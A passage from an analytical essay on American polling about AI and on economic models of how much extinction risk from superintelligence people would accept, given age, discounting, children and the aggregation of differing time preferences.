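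| Government has regulated AI too little | 74% | 64% | 67% | 70% |

Adults under 30 are the most pessimistic on nearly every question. They are even the most worried about children's safety online, although people aged 30 to 49 are more likely to have children at home. Older people are the most likely to think AI will help medical research, but few of them expect to gain personally, partly because 29% of people aged 65 and over told Pew they weren't sure.

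Polls differ on which age group is keenest to slow AI down. In a poll for The Economist in May, YouGov (2026) found that 79% of people aged 65 and over thought AI was developing too fast, compared with 64% of people under 30. In Pew's February survey, the share was 61% to 65% in every age group. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults in late September and found the reverse of YouGov's result. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that people under 30 were more concerned than people aged 60 and over, but gives no percentages by age.

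How the pollsters recruit people may explain part of this. YouGov surveys people who sign up for its panel, whereas NORC draws a random sample. Pew also let people answer "not sure", which older people tend to choose more often. If a poll leaves that answer out, some unsure older people may choose "too fast" instead.

Opinion among young adults was also changing quickly. Pew has asked since 2021 whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. The table gives the share who were more concerned, from *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026).

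| Age | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

In 2024 the oldest group was 20 points more concerned than the youngest, but by 2026 the gap was 4 points. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) describes a similar change. The share of adults under 30 who think AI does more harm than good rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

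A change in risk attitudes probably isn't the cause, because these attitudes change only slowly with age. Young adults' expectations have changed much faster. The share who thought AI would reduce the number of US jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026. Expected job losses can't be the whole explanation, though, because people aged 50 to 64 also became slightly more likely to expect them while becoming less concerned about AI overall.

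Political differences are larger than most of these age gaps. In the September poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*).

### Worry about extinction

The most prominent figures on extinction cover the whole public or political groups. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 73% of Americans in September were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. When asked what American AI companies should do, 30% said the companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and 47% said they should slow down. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern has risen among liberals from 42% in 2023 to 61%, while among conservatives it has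 barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

No poll seems to have tested whether parenthood predicts worry about extinction, and other direct tests are hard to find. The closest evidence is Gazmararian's experiment, in which thinking about children made people slightly more willing to give something up for the next generation. YouGov could probably compare parents with other adults, since it asks respondents both about extinction and whether they have children.

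Parents' optimism about their own lives is a poor guide to whether they fear AI ending humanity. In a 2023 YouGov survey, 63% of people who often used AI tools were at least somewhat concerned about this, compared with 37% of people who never used them. In Annenberg's survey, heavy users were the most hopeful about AI's effect on the country. The surveys are three years apart, but people can find a technology useful and also fear that a later version could kill everyone.

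### Beliefs about risk and tolerance of it

A person who wants AI to slow down may think a catastrophe is likely, or may be unwilling to accept even a small chance of one. Suppose Anna and Ben would each accept at most a 2% risk of catastrophe in return for AI's benefits. Anna thinks the risk is 1% and Ben thinks it is 10%. If a pollster asks whether AI should slow down, Anna will say no and Ben will say yes, although both tolerate the same risk. Carla also thinks the risk is 10% but would accept up to 20%, so she will say no.

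Estimates of the risk from AI vary widely. When Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans how likely AI was to cause human extinction by 2100, the most common answer was about 1% and the median was about 15%. With differences that large, people could disagree sharply about AI policy even if they all had the same attitude to risk. This makes it hard to infer people's attitudes to risk from polls, and harder to combine the views of people who disagree about probabilities.

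Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction doesn't necessarily make it a priority for voters. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters in which 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction was likely but didn't name AI, so only about 2% thought it was likely and did name AI. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction was likely, close to the 6% among all voters. Some may think that extinction is centuries away, or that no politician can prevent it. Others may have called it "likely" without taking the question very seriously.

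Questions about concern are especially hard to interpret. Someone who is "very concerned" about extinction may think it is likely, or may think it would be terrible even if it is unlikely. Quinnipiac's question about safety standards is more informative because it mentions a downside. Quinnipiac found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent standards "even if it slows down AI development". But the question doesn't specify how long the delay would be or how much safer the standards would make AI.

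A survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), an organisation that campaigns on AI risk, asked Americans separately about the likelihood of harm from advanced AI and the reasons for and against developing it. Half thought it very likely that advanced AI would seriously harm humanity if companies developed it without proper safeguards. Majorities considered the benefits a good reason to develop it and the risks a good reason not to. Asking separately is an improvement, but the answers don't show whether people consider the risks a good reason not to develop AI because harm seems likely or because even a small risk seems too much.

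Pollsters could use two questions to separate people's beliefs about AI risk from their tolerance of it. The first would ask respondents to estimate the chance that AI will cause human extinction by a given date. The second would give them a chance and ask whether they accept it: "Suppose a new AI would cure most cancers within ten years, but had a 1% chance of killing everyone. Should it be launched?" The pollster would then raise or lower the 1% after each answer, as Horn and Kiss did with sums of money, until the respondent changed their mind. The percentage at which the answer changed would be the person's acceptable risk for that benefit.

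Varying when the cures would arrive would help explain a respondent's answer. If an 80-year-old accepted much less risk for cures thirty years away than for cures five years away, the likely reason is that she doesn't expect to live to see the later ones. If a father's answer stayed the same when the cures would come too late for him but in time for his children, he probably cares about more than his own gain.

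The method has drawbacks. People find small probabilities hard to think about, and some will reject the imaginary figure and answer from their own beliefs. Someone convinced that AI is harmless may accept a stated 5% risk because they don't believe in it. Researchers could check for this by asking people for their own estimates first, then testing whether those who think AI is safe also accept higher imaginary risks. They could then compare parents with childless people of the same age who give similar estimates. If the parents still accepted less risk, the difference would be hard to attribute to their beliefs about AI.

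## How age, discounting and children change the acceptable risk from AI

To name the highest risk of catastrophe they would accept from a new AI, a person must weigh what they could gain against what they could lose. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) works through this calculation on the existing-people view, which judges a choice only by its effects on people now alive. Much of his earlier work was about how much future generations would lose if humanity went extinct, but here he leaves the all-generations view for later work.

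### Forty years or 1,400

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. If the launch succeeds, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's mortality hazard at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. People would then live another 1,400 years on average. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With a probability *x* of failure, launching raises life expectancy if

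(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

Some writers have compared building superintelligence to Russian roulette. Bostrom thinks it is more like dangerous heart surgery for a patient who will otherwise die. About 170,000 people die every day, and never building superintelligence would do nothing to save them.

The 97% figure depends on valuing every year of life equally, however far away it is. Few people consider a 1,400-year life 35 times as good as a 40-year one, as this assumption implies.

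### Discounting and the years a person has left

Let m₀ be a person's mortality hazard before the launch, m₁ the hazard after a successful one, and *r* the pure discount rate. At a constant hazard *m*, a person can expect to live 1/m more years. Discounting reduces the value of those years to 1/(r + m), measured in years lived today. Launching is therefore worthwhile if (1 − x)/(r + m₁) is greater than 1/(r + m₀), which gives

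acceptable risk = 1 − (r + m₁)/(r + m₀).

For someone with 40 years left, m₀ is 2.5%. At a discount rate of 3%, the acceptable risk is 1 − 3.07/5.5, or 44%. The table shows the acceptable risk for people with different numbers of years left.

| Pure discount rate | 60 years left | 40 years left | 10 years left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96% | 97% | 99% |
| 0.5% | 74% | 81% | 95% |
| 1.5% | 50% | 61% | 86% |
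| 3% | 34% | 44% | 76% |
| 5% | 24% | 32% | 66% |

Without discounting, age hardly matters, because 1,400 years is far more than anyone has left now. At a 3% discount rate, those 1,400 years have a present value of only 32.6 years. The remaining life of a person who has 60 years left is already worth 21.4 years, so they would be risking about two-thirds of the possible total to gain the rest. A person with 10 years left would be risking only 7.7.

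A pure discount rate of 3% is high, though Bostrom calls it medium. The British Treasury uses a pure rate of 0.5% and discounts effects on health and life at 1.5%. The choice between these rates matters more than whether successful AI would let people live for 1,400 years or forever. At 3%, living forever instead of 1,400 years would raise the acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left only from 44% to 45%.

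Assuming a constant risk of death probably exaggerates how much AI risk young people would accept. It gives someone with 60 years left a 15% chance of dying within ten years, whereas a healthy 20-year-old's chance is under 1%. If that person were certain to live exactly 60 more years, their acceptable risk at a 3% discount rate would be 15%, not 34%. Most deaths in rich countries come in old age, so 15% is probably closer to the truth. The same change makes little difference to someone with 10 years left, whose acceptable risk falls from 76% to 73%. The gap between young and old is therefore probably wider than the table suggests. The gap comes mostly from differences in mortality, since measured patience hardly varies with age.

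### Children, parents and grandparents

Concern for a grandchild can make an old person more cautious. Suppose a woman with 10 years left cares as much about a grandson with 60 years left as about herself. At a 3% discount rate, their remaining lives without a launch come to 7.7 and 21.4 discounted years, or 29.1 together. After a successful launch, the total would be 65.1. Her acceptable risk is therefore 1 − 29.1/65.1, or 55%, compared with 76% if she considered only herself.

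Bostrom recognises that grandparents may want a later launch for this reason. But he notes that younger people also love their parents and grandparents, who have less time to wait, so concern for kin may be "roughly a wash". This is right if each side cares equally about the other. The grandson would accept a 34% risk for himself alone, and 55% if he counted his grandmother's life equally. The average of the risks the two would accept is 55% whether each counts only their own life or both lives equally.

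But many people care more about their children than about their parents. If the grandmother and grandson both gave each year of his life twice the weight of a year of hers, each would accept a 48% risk, so concern for kin would lower the average by 7 percentage points.

The evidence on what parents pay for safety gives some idea of the right weight. Suppose a father pays twice as much for his daughter's safety as for his own, which is within the range studies have found. Part of the difference reflects her longer remaining life, which the formula already includes. But at a discount rate of 3%, her 75 remaining years are worth only 1.24 times as much as his 42, so he is giving each year of her life about 1.6 times the weight of a year of his.

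Middle-aged people often have both children and elderly parents. This table gives the acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left to live, at a 3% discount rate, if each child has 60 years left and each parent has 10.

| Whose lives the person counts | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Only their own | 44% |
| Their own and two children's, equally | 38% |
| Their own, two children's and two parents', equally | 53% |
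| The same five, with each child counting double and each parent half | 43% |

Counting two children lowers the acceptable risk by only about 7 points, less than raising the discount rate from 3% to 5% does. The effect is small because a successful launch would also give the children 1,400 years of life. A parent who dreads losing a child therefore has a reason to want the cure as well as a strong reason to fear the catastrophe. With the unequal weights in the last row, the acceptable risk is almost the same as for someone who thinks only of themselves, so Bostrom's remark holds up fairly well for this family.

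This argument is weaker for a grandmother whose parents are dead. If all her close relatives are younger than she is, her concern for them can only make her more cautious. These calculations also leave out descendants who haven't been born yet.

### Waiting for safer AI

An acceptable risk of 44% means that launching now is better than never launching, but launching in five years could be better still. Bostrom therefore builds a second model, in which work on safety reduces the risk by a constant percentage each year. Waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens.

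If the risk falls continuously at rate *s*, and life is no better after the launch except for being longer, launching immediately is best only when the current risk is below

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r + s).

Suppose the risk falls by 10% a year, which makes *s* about 0.105, and the discount rate is 3%. Someone with 40 years left should launch immediately only if the risk is below 15%, compared with 44% if the choice were now or never. The threshold falls from 34% to 10% for someone with 60 years left, and from 76% to 42% for someone with 10 years left. A poll that asked only about launching now or never would make people look much more willing to launch than they are.

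Delay is much worse for older people. At a 3% discount rate, waiting one year for a perfectly safe AI is as bad as a 9% risk of catastrophe for someone with 10 years left to live, a 2.4% risk for someone with 40 years left, and a 1.6% risk for someone with 60. If a year's research would reduce the risk by 5 percentage points, people with 40 or 60 years left should want to wait, but those with 10 should not.

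Bostrom finds that the best delay is usually no more than a few years. It is longest when the risk starts very high and research reduces it slowly but steadily. A long wait is unnecessary if the research progresses very fast, and if it progresses very slowly, waiting is nearly pointless unless the initial risk is extreme.

Discounting can lengthen or shorten the delay. The figures below are from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* and assume an initial 80% risk of catastrophe. "Twice as good" means that each year of life after a successful launch is worth two years of life before it.

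| Life after launch | Yearly fall in risk | Delay at 1.5% | Delay at 3% | Delay at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No better, only longer | 10% | 14.9 years | 15.8 years | 16.9 years |
| No better, only longer | 1% | 49.7 years | 75.8 years | 102.5 years |
| Twice as good | 10% | 12.2 years | 11.1 years | 10.1 years |
| Twice as good | 1% | 21.9 years | 27.1 years | 31.4 years |

If AI makes life longer but no better, the benefit is centuries away. Impatient people care less about it and more about staying alive now, so they wait longer. If AI also makes life better, they want the improvement soon, which is a reason to hurry. Bostrom attributes this reversal to how much better life becomes, but the last row shows that the speed of safety research matters too. When research is slow, impatience lengthens the delay even if life becomes twice as good.

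The long delays look strange on the existing-people view, because after 76 years about 85% of the people who made the decision would be dead. They would still wait because an 80% risk is so high that most of them do better living out their ordinary lives.

Bostrom also allows for people valuing each extra year less as their lives get longer. He applies the curved utility function that economists use for consumption to discounted years of life. His medium value for θ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 0.26, which comes from health research. With this value, the delays are somewhat longer, and in the choice between now and never, the acceptable risk for someone with 40 years left falls from 44% to 35%.

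That curve may understate how much people dislike risk. Bostrom notes that few people would take a coin toss that could either double their remaining life or end it. Yet with a θ of 0.26 and no discounting, the formula implies that someone would accept up to a 40% chance of immediate death to double their remaining life. The carers interviewed in London would accept only a 21% chance of immediate death to escape ten years of severe arthritis. The choice of curve matters a great deal, because a θ of 1 or more makes immediate death infinitely bad in this formula, so no risk of it is acceptable.

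In the most detailed version of his model, Bostrom separates the time before developers can build superintelligence from the time after. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers have the actual system to study. The fastest progress might last weeks or months, followed by about a year of slower gains and then a long period with little improvement. The best plan is often to reach the second stage quickly and then pause for a few months or years, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Safety tests improve this plan if developers are willing to keep waiting when the system fails them.

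### Models that count later generations

Economists usually ask what a planner should do for a society that could last indefinitely, so their approach is closer to the all-generations view. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) weighs faster economic growth against the risk of extinction. In the working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), each year of using advanced AI raises consumption by 10% but carries a 1% risk of ending humanity.

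Jones estimates that a year of life in the United States is worth about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1% risk of extinction is therefore as bad as losing 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. As people get richer, they value a year of life more relative to consumption, so the planner should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times yearly consumption.

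How long people should use the AI depends on their risk aversion, θ. If θ is 1, they should use it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer but taking a total extinction risk of about one in three. If θ is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, they shouldn't start, because the risk is already as bad as losing 12% of consumption.

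The discount rate makes no difference in this simple model, because all the growth and all the risk arrive at once and both affect every later year in the same proportion. By contrast, raising θ from 1 to 2 cuts the total risk by a factor of eight.

Jones makes an exception for AI that reduces mortality. Extra consumption is worth less to people as they get richer, but extra years of life don't lose value in the same way. If AI extends life, a planner may accept a large risk of extinction even with a θ of 2 and a low discount rate. This explains much of the gap between Jones's 4% and Bostrom's 97%, since the benefit Bostrom considers is a longer life.

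*The Economics of p(doom)*, by the economists Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner, uses a model in which patience can affect how much risk is acceptable. A planner chooses between ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with no risk of extinction, and much faster growth with a chance that everyone dies immediately. The table gives the results for growth of 30% a year. The last column is the share of consumption that the planner would give up every year, forever, to remove a 10% risk of immediate extinction.

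| Pure discount rate | Acceptable risk, θ = 1 | Acceptable risk, θ = 1.5 | Share given up for safety, θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 88% | 0.08% | Nearly 100% |
| 1% | 69% | 0.22% | 98% |
| 3% | 45% | 0.28% | 87% |
| 5% | 34% | 0.28% | 81% |

A more patient planner always gives up more for safety, but doesn't always accept less risk. With a θ of 1, a patient planner accepts more risk, because faster growth keeps making people noticeably better off for as long as it lasts. With a θ of 1.5, welfare has a ceiling that ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to. Rapid growth only gets them there sooner, which matters less to a patient planner, who therefore accepts less risk. Growiec and Prettner prefer a θ above 1, which agrees with most estimates of individual risk aversion.

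The tiny figures for a θ of 1.5 also depend on how bad death is in the model. Growiec and Prettner's results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much as someone whose life is no better than death. With a θ of 1.5, people today would already have 99.5% of the highest possible welfare, so AI could add almost nothing. Jones's estimate of the value of life implies a share of about 86% with a θ of 2, which leaves more to gain. Both models support caution when θ is well above 1, but 0.28% is not a reliable estimate of the acceptable risk.

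*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a different way that children matter. The risk of dying alone and the risk of dying with everyone else make a purely selfish person equally impatient. If someone who cares about their descendants dies alone, the descendants can still enjoy the future, but extinction would kill them too. The paper also describes a perverse effect of this, in which people who come to believe that extinction is likely may care less about the future and so do less to prevent extinction.

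In the extreme version of this idea, a mother believes that her children's lives fully make up for the loss of her own, and that her grandchildren's lives make up for the loss of her children's. Individual deaths then no longer reduce the value of the future, so m₀ and m₁ both drop out of Bostrom's formula. At any positive discount rate, she would accept no risk for longer life alone. She might still take a risk to make her descendants' lives better, but not to replace the next generation with a longer-lived version of this one.

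### When patience favours caution

The effect of patience is easier to see if we apply both views to the same choice. Suppose people can launch AI now at some risk, or wait 20 years and launch it with no risk. For the existing-people view, we assume a person with 40 years left to live. For the all-generations view, we assume that humanity would otherwise last indefinitely with a constant population, and that a successful launch doubles the value of each year of life. The table gives the highest risk at which launching now is better than waiting.

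| Pure discount rate | Own life: longer only | Own life: longer and twice as good | All generations: life twice as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 37% | 41% | 5% |
| 1.5% | 33% | 44% | 13% |
| 3% | 29% | 48% | 23% |
| 5% | 25% | 51% | 32% |

In the first column, patient people have more reason to favour an early launch, because they put more value on the centuries they could miss by dying during the wait. They have more reason to favour waiting in the last column, because a 20-year delay is a very small loss to humanity compared with the loss of its whole future. With no discounting, the figure in the last column would be zero.

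The middle column, where life also becomes better, complicates this reversal because patience slightly favours waiting even for someone who counts only their own life. The difference between the two views is bigger. For a person with a discount rate of 0.5% a year, moving from the existing-people view to the all-generations view lowers the highest worthwhile risk from about 40% to 5%. At a rate of 5%, the views are much closer. The same vote would therefore be much stronger evidence of whether people cared about later generations if it came from patient people than from impatient ones.

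Whether these disagreements matter in practice depends on how much a delay reduces the risk. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, November 2026) studies rules that limit both the monthly risk of catastrophe and how late new AI capabilities may arrive. Nobody knows how productive safety research is. If it is productive, a short delay can keep the risk below the limit, but otherwise regulators can't meet both limits.

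Gan's example covers the period from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed this takes 18 months, and the rules allow at most 12 more months. The final system would be 57 times as dangerous as the limit permits. Safety research must therefore halve the danger almost six times, and at the assumed pace each halving takes at least 2.9 months.

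Gan proposes that a company first devote all its computing power to safety research, then carry out the development it postponed. Because computing power keeps growing, that development will take a smaller share of it, leaving the rest for safety research. Even if safety research is only just productive enough for this plan to work, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75% to 8%, while customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These figures build on judgements by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

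Bostrom's formula can convert Gan's risks into welfare, which Gan doesn't do. At a discount rate of 3%, someone with 10 years left gets the equivalent of 8 years of life from a launch now with a 75% risk, and 27 years from a launch a year later with an 8% risk. Even the person with the least time to wait should therefore choose the delay. The comparison is rough because Gan's catastrophe is a permanent loss of human control, which might not kill everyone. Age and concern for descendants matter most when a delay reduces the risk only slightly.

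### Objections to the existing-people calculation

Bostrom's highest figures depend on successful AI bringing radical life extension. If it added only 20 years to the average person's remaining 40, the acceptable risk would be 33% without discounting and 15% with a 3% discount rate. Treatments could also fail or be available only to some people. At the 3% rate, someone who thinks they have an even chance of gaining the full 1,400 years or nothing would accept a 28% risk, instead of 44%.

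Bostrom also accepts that an effective treatment for ageing would justify a much longer wait for superintelligence. If the age-related decline in health were about to slow by 90%, waiting 50 years would carry less risk of death than waiting 10 years does now. He doubts that medicine will advance this quickly without superintelligence, partly because clinical trials take time, but he doesn't estimate how likely it is. He treats it as a separate scenario, so if it is reasonably likely, the main results make waiting look worse than it is.

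Average remaining life can also rise under a launch that hardly anyone would consider acceptable. Bostrom suggests that *x* could stand for the expected share of the population that dies at the launch. A launch certain to kill 96% of people and give the rest 1,400 years would then pass his first test, since average remaining life would rise from 40 years to 56.

In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Häggström objects that the calculation counts only people's well-being, while most people also care about other things. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for the chance to live to 1,000. An advocate of the calculation could reply that such people are confused about their own interests, but Häggström considers this paternalism, and an especially bad kind when everyone could die as a result. His guess about the average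 person is untested, but the carers' answers about arthritis suggest that many people are far more cautious than Bostrom's formula implies.

Häggström also criticises Bostrom for saying nothing about consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone launches superintelligence, though he doesn't demand unanimity, since that would amount to a ban. The surgery comparison leaves out the fact that a company launching superintelligence chooses for everybody, whereas a patient can choose surgery for themselves.

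Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom ignores future generations. Bostrom says so openly in a passage that Häggström calls a "deniability clause", because it would let Bostrom disown reckless policies that others base on the paper. Bostrom also warns that his analysis doesn't by itself support any policy, and he lists many ways a badly designed pause could backfire. He has told critics that he doesn't consider the existing-people view the whole truth about ethics, though he thinks it may be part of a better view. He also thinks governments already come closer to serving their living citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live.

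Giving even a little weight to future people can change how much risk from AI is acceptable. Suppose the risk starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year. With no discounting, Bostrom's model implies that the average person should wait eight months and launch at a risk of 19%. If that person would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations, they could wait almost 11 years, by which time the risk would be 6%.

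## Combining different discount rates and risk tolerances

People who differ in patience or in the risk they accept still have to share one launch date for superintelligence. A society therefore needs an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences into one collective choice. Averaging those preferences can unintentionally favour one side, even though it seems fair.

### Averaging two people's patience

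Suppose Rose discounts future welfare at 1% a year and Tom at 7%, and they share every cost and benefit equally. The table shows how much weight each gives to a later benefit, and the single discount rate that would produce the average of the two weights.

| Years away | Rose's weight | Tom's weight | Average weight | Rate implied by the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 93.2% | 96.1% | 4.0% |
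| 10 | 90.5% | 49.7% | 70.1% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 3.0% | 31.8% | 2.3% |
| 100 | 36.8% | 0.1% | 18.4% | 1.7% |

The implied rate starts at the midpoint of their two rates and falls towards Rose's 1%. Tom gives distant dates so little weight that he adds almost nothing to the average. Rose therefore dominates decisions about the next century, even though they formally have an equal say.

This can change how much risk from AI the pair would accept. The earlier choice was between launching AI now at some risk and launching it safely in 20 years. All generations count, and a successful launch doubles the value of each later year. Rose would accept a 9% risk to launch now, and Tom 38%. Together they would accept 28% if they averaged their discount rates and used 4%, but only 13% if they added up their discounted welfare instead.

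Averaging the weights can also make the pair change their minds. Suppose they can each have 10 units of welfare now or 13 in ten years, and will later face a choice between 10 units in year 30 and 13 in year 40. The table shows what each option is worth today.

| Option | Worth to Rose | Worth to Tom | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units now | 10.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 13 units in year 10 | 11.8 | 6.5 | 18.2 |
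| 10 units in year 30 | 7.4 | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| 13 units in year 40 | 8.7 | 0.8 | 9.5 |

Rose and Tom must choose together between 10 units of benefit now and 13 in ten years. Rose always prefers to wait, and Tom always prefers the 10 units. Today, Tom would lose more from waiting than Rose would gain, so they take the 10 units. When they plan ahead for a choice between 10 units in year 30 and 13 in year 40, Tom hardly cares either way, so they follow Rose's preference and plan to wait. But when year 30 comes, they face the same choice as today and take the 10 units, although neither of them has changed their preferences.

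A pause in AI development could fail in this way. If a ten-year pause raised the value of a launch from 10 to 13, Rose and Tom would approve it for any starting date more than about 12 years away, then cancel it as the date approached. Pakhnin (2021), in *Collective Choice with Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, gives a similar example of a planner who starts an expensive project one year and abandons it halfway through the next.

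The pair would be less likely to plan a shorter pause and then drop it. A one-year pause would have to raise the value of the launch by 4.0% to be worthwhile for them if it started now, and by 3.6% if it started in five years. They would drop the later pause only if its benefit fell between those two figures. If their discount rates were 0% and 70%, the thresholds would be much further apart, at 34% for a pause now and 1.5% for the later one. *Aggregation of Heterogeneous Time Preferences* (Gollier and Zeckhauser, 2005) cites a study in which individual rates varied that much, but those rates came from choices about money and probably exaggerate how much people disagree about the value of future welfare.

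### Why a fixed rate doesn't solve the problem

Rose and Tom could avoid changing their minds by always using a 4% discount rate, but they would then reject some plans they both like. Suppose a plan gives each of them 1 unit of welfare now, takes away 6 in 25 years and gives 7 in 50 years. Rose values the plan at +0.57 because the last benefit matters a lot to her. Tom values it at +0.17 because he doesn't care much about the loss in 25 years. At 4%, the plan is worth −0.26, so they would reject it.

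Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, proved that this dilemma is general. Their theorem applies to a group whose members all experience the same outcomes and each discount at a constant rate, but whose rates differ. It assumes that the group ranks plans with a smooth utility function and respects unanimity, which means that if everyone prefers one plan to another, the group does too. Unless the group simply follows one member, whom economists call a dictator, its choices must be time-inconsistent. (People with the same discount rate and the same utility function count as one member here.)

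The proof starts from an older result by the economist Tjalling Koopmans. If postponing two plans by the same amount never changes how a group ranks them, and periods in which the plans are identical don't affect the ranking either, the group must discount at a single constant rate. That rate must be some member's own. If it were lower than all of theirs, the group would sometimes postpone a benefit that everyone wants sooner. If it were higher, the group would sometimes take a benefit early when everyone would rather wait. If it were between their rates, there would be a plan like the one above, with an early gain, a loss in the middle and a late gain, that everyone likes but the group rejects. A similar argument shows that the group must also adopt that member's view of how good each outcome is.

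The theorem applies only when there are more than two dates. With only two, the group could average its members' discount factors without either problem, because there would be no middle period in which to put a loss.

Voting doesn't solve the problem either. In an example adapted from Jackson and Yariv, three voters choose between plans that change their welfare in three periods. The first voter cares only about the present, the second gives each period half the weight of the one before, and the third doesn't discount.

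| Plan | First voter | Second voter | Third voter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: no change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B: +1, then −6, then +6 | +1 | −0.5 | +1 |
| C: +2, then −6, then +3 | +2 | −0.25 | −1 |

Plan B beats A by two votes to one, C beats B, and A beats C. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore decide the winner.

Jackson and Yariv (2014), in *Present Bias and Collective Dynamic Choice in the Lab*, also tested how people choose on behalf of others. The 60 participants acted as planners for groups of three, whose members had discount factors assigned by the researchers. In one choice, a planner could give an impatient member and a patient member 105 each, or give them 32 and 144. Delaying both options by one period reduced their values to 21 and 95 for the first option, and 6 and 130 for the second. The first option had the higher total value without the delay, but the delay reversed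 this. More than a third of the planners switched from the first option to the second when both were delayed.

Across the related choices, three-quarters of the planners were biased towards the present in this way, and only one planner was consistent. Their own impatience can't explain this, because nobody had to wait for a payment and the planners saw amounts that the researchers had already discounted. The bias came from adding up or balancing other people's payoffs. Just under a third of planners chose as if they cared only about the total, while the others also seemed to dislike inequality.

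### Keeping to a plan by changing the weights

In *Time consistency and time invariance in collective intertemporal choice*, Millner and Heal (2018) reply that Jackson and Yariv's definition of time consistency includes too much. It combines keeping to a plan with a separate property, time invariance, which means treating every date alike. In 2056, a time-invariant group would weigh the decades ahead exactly as it weighs the decades after 2026 today. Jackson and Yariv's theorem requires both properties, but Millner and Heal show that a group whose members have different discount rates can keep to its plans without a dictator if it gives up time invariance.

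To do so, the group must change how much each member counts as time passes. If Rose and Tom start with equal weights, Rose's weight after *t* years must be

e^(−0.01t) / (e^(−0.01t) + e^(−0.07t)).

That comes to 86% after 30 years and 95% after 50. In year 30, the pair would value 13 units in ten years at 11.0 units now, so they would keep to their plan to wait. But Tom would have only 14% of the say by then, and eventually almost none. *On the time consistency of collective preferences* (Alcalá, 2016) finds the same result in a model where people also save and invest, and where the influence of everyone except the most patient shrinks towards zero.

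Millner and Heal defend unequal weights with a story about twins, Ada and Bertha, who inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60. Ada spends hers quickly and Bertha saves. When the twins are 70, a planner who treats every date alike would consider only their future welfare and give Ada some of Bertha's savings. Most people would find this unfair, since Ada has already enjoyed her share. Giving less weight to Ada's wishes at 70 takes that into account.

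This defence doesn't work as well when different people are alive at different dates. In Millner and Heal's other example, a country discovers enough oil to last for generations. They predict that each generation will weigh its own members' opinions afresh when deciding how much to extract, though they don't present this as a moral ideal. A plan to pause AI development in 2056 is similar. An impatient 25-year-old in 2056 will have had no early benefits from decisions made in 2026, so it is hard to see why their opinion should count for only 14%. A pause planned for two years from now would involve mostly the same people, but Rose's weight would have risen only to 53%.

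Millner and Heal also criticise the laboratory study because its planners made one-off choices between fixed options and did not choose again after a period had passed. The study therefore shows that planners rank options differently when both are delayed, but not that they would abandon a plan they had already begun.

A group could also make its plan hard to reverse, for example by passing a law that only a large majority can repeal. Jackson and Yariv suggest that groups may need such commitments. Pakhnin describes another approach, in which a planner anticipates later changes of mind and chooses the best plan that they would actually follow. If Rose and Tom did this, they would not count on the pause in year 30 when deciding what to do today.

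### Goods that people can divide

The conflict is milder when people don't have to consume things at the same time. Pakhnin compares a village meadow with a fishing ground. Villagers can divide the meadow into plots and each graze their own at any pace, but they can't divide the fish because they move around.

Gollier and Zeckhauser analyse the divisible case. If a group divides its income efficiently, so that nobody could gain without someone else losing, impatient members get more early on and patient members get more later. The group's discount rate at any date is an average of its members' rates, weighted by how well each of them tolerates changes in consumption:

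group rate = (T₁r₁ + T₂r₂) / (T₁ + T₂)

Here r₁ and r₂ are the two members' discount rates, and T₁ and T₂ are their tolerances. With the utility formula from the first section, tolerance is c/θ, consumption divided by the coefficient of relative risk aversion. So if everyone has the same θ, people who consume more have more influence on the group's rate. The table gives the results for Rose and Tom if their total income stays constant, θ is 1 and they start with equal shares.

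| Year | Rose's share of income | Tom's share of income | Group's discount rate in that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 4.0% |
| 25 | 82% | 18% | 2.1% |
| 50 | 95% | 5% | 1.3% |
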